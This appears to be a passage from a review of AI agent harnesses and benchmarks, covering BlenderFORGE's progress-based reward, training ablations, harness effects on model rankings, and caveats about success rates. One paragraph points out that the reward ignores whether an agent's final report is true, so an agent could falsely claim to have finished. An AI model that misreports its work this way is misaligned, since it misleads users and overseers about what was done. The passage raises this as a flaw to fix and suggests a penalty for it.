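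*BlenderFORGE* (November 2026) trains agents over several rounds of feedback instead. Each task starts with a Blender scene that a program has altered, for instance by moving a chair. The agent receives a description of the current scene and pictures of the current and desired scenes from the same cameras. It can run any Blender script and request a new picture. The harness has the exact state of the desired scene but doesn't give it to the agent.

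When the agent stops, the harness compares the scene with the goal. If D₀ is the difference at the start and D₁ is the difference at the end, the agent's progress is

P = (D₀ − D₁) / D₀

with anything below zero counted as zero. Suppose the chair starts with a difference of 0.40 from its goal and ends with 0.10. Progress is 0.75. If the agent pushes the chair further away, progress is zero.

The measure of difference depends on the task. For moved objects, the harness samples points on each object's surface and measures how far they are from the same object in the goal scene. It measures each object separately so that a large sofa doesn't outweigh a small cup. For lights and materials, it compares pictures. For changes to an object's shape, it uses both pictures and the values stored in Blender.

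The full reward is (1 − λ)P + λA, where λ is a small number and A, at most 1, rewards valid code that changes the scene. If λ were 0.05 and A were 1, the chair would earn 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05, or about 0.76. An untrained model rarely makes progress, so without the λA term almost every early attempt would score zero and the model would have little to learn from.

Before this stage, the developers trained the model on transcripts of GPT-5.2 doing similar tasks, and on general material such as coding problems. They tested combinations of the three stages with Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. A placement task counted as a success if the agent removed at least half of the original difference:

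| Training | Success on placement tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 8.5% |
| Transcripts | 24.0% |
| Transcripts and reinforcement learning | 21.0% |
| Transcripts and general material | 25.5% |
| All three | 36.0% |

Reinforcement learning helped a model trained on both the general material and the transcripts, but slightly hurt one trained only on the transcripts. After all three stages of training, a second model, Qwen3.5-9B, improved from 3% to 40%. GPT-5.2 reached 63% without any of this training.

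Some of the improvement carried over to new tasks. On BlenderGym, where the edits are similar to those in training, Qwen3.5-9B's success at placing objects rose from 20% to 36%. The developers also tested the agent on 20 tasks of a kind absent from training, which required pointing the camera at a named object. Valid results rose from 10% to 35%, but the trained agent's camera still pointed 143 degrees away from the object on average. The agent had learned something general about operating Blender, but couldn't aim a camera reliably. All the tests were in Blender, so they don't show whether the skill would transfer to FreeCAD.

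The reward depends only on the scene and the agent's actions, not on whether its last message is true. An agent that leaves the chair halfway to its goal gets the same reward whether it reports this or claims to have finished. Training with this reward can therefore make an agent more capable without making it more dependable. A developer could add a penalty for false completion claims, since the harness already measures how far the scene is from the goal.

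### Stronger models and the harness

The harness may stop mattering if models keep improving. The best evidence comes from Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026). *Beyond the Model* compared a minimal harness with more elaborate ones. On a public leaderboard for repairing software bugs, an elaborate harness called OpenHands beat the minimal one by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 with its successor, Claude Sonnet 4. The retries in the Blender experiment also helped weaker models most. Gains in points have to shrink as a model's score approaches 100%, but the user still benefits less from the harness because there are fewer failures left for it to fix.

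*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) suggests that the first parts of a harness to become unnecessary tend to be detailed instructions and search tricks that make up for a model's weaknesses. Willison's one-sentence request to GPT-6 Astra fits this view, since it replaced the specialised roles that LLMR and SceneCraft needed.

But Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern on larger tasks, such as writing a whole program, where only the more capable models could take full advantage of the elaborate harness. Adding five components to the minimal harness raised the scores of two strong open models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro, by 7.4 and 6.2 points. The most reliable gains came from structured tools for reading and editing files and from helper agents designed for the task. Compressing the conversation and adding general-purpose helpers sometimes hurt performance.

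*Harness-Zero* (2026) tested a harness in which a second copy of the model reviews every step and can replace it before it runs. This harness scored 1 point higher than one made of ordinary code with GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 points higher with DeepSeek V4 Pro, but 12 points lower with the much weaker Qwen3.6-35B. The Qwen reviewer replaced two-thirds of the steps, and its replacements did more harm than good overall. Some harnesses seem to help only when the model is good enough.

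The harness still makes a large difference to leading models. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five models in the same four harnesses. On 63 difficult command-line tasks, two of the models changed places:

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% |
| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% |

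*When Agents Fail* (2026) also found that changing the harness can reverse the order of models within a benchmark.

Much depended on whether the harness returned failures in a form the model could use. PI sets no time limit on commands, and 34 runs hung on a command that never finished, leaving the model without feedback. GPT-6 Astra avoided much of this risk by setting its own time limits on most commands, but other models still needed the harness to set them.

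None of these studies settles whether the harness has come to matter less over time. The comparison of four harnesses used models from roughly the same period, and *BlenderFORGE* tested several generations of models in only one harness. Newer models usually did better in *BlenderFORGE*, with success at placing objects rising from 17% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 32.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The claim is most convincing for parts of the harness that supply skill, such as worked examples or advice about a renamed command, and much weaker for parts that supply information. However capable a model is, it can't know the height of a particular table unless the harness lets it look. *3DHarnessBench* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on rebuilding objects as Blender code, and all seven produced closer copies when they could explore the object in 3D instead of only seeing pictures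 of it. Backups and independent checks are also likely to last, because they limit the damage from a model's mistakes, and stronger models will still sometimes make them.

### From a benchmark score to a user's own work

A published success rate depends on the mix of tasks tested. If an office ordered nine basic CAD parts for every advanced one, about 17% of GPT-5.2's results would be invalid, based on its rates for levels 1 and 3. With the proportions reversed, the figure would be 62%.

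The success rate also depends on the tolerance. In *BlenderFORGE*, GPT-5.2 succeeded at 63% of placement tasks when half of the original difference could remain, but at only 27% when no more than a tenth could, with the same agent and scenes. Because these tolerances are relative, a user who needs a chair within a centimetre of its place can't work out the success rate from either number.

Model rankings usually reflect the harness as well as the model. Lin and colleagues ran most models in their developers' own harnesses, so the order may be different in others. The scores also don't account for price. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 66 points at about $1 per task, while Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 62 at about $21.

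Finally, many benchmarks run each task only once. In the games experiment, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 18 games in Claude Code and 18 in Codex, but it completed only ten games in both. The harnesses may suit different games, or the difference may be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues would have needed repeated runs in each harness to tell which.

For the same reason, GPT-6 Astra's Pass^3 on the games could be anywhere from about 17%, if it were equally likely to complete every game, to 55%, if it always completed the same 26. A user can learn more by running a few typical tasks several times and measuring the results, but establishing high reliability takes many runs. Even after 30 correct results in a row, the failure rate could be almost 10%, because an agent that fails 9.5% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting 30 in a row right (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05).
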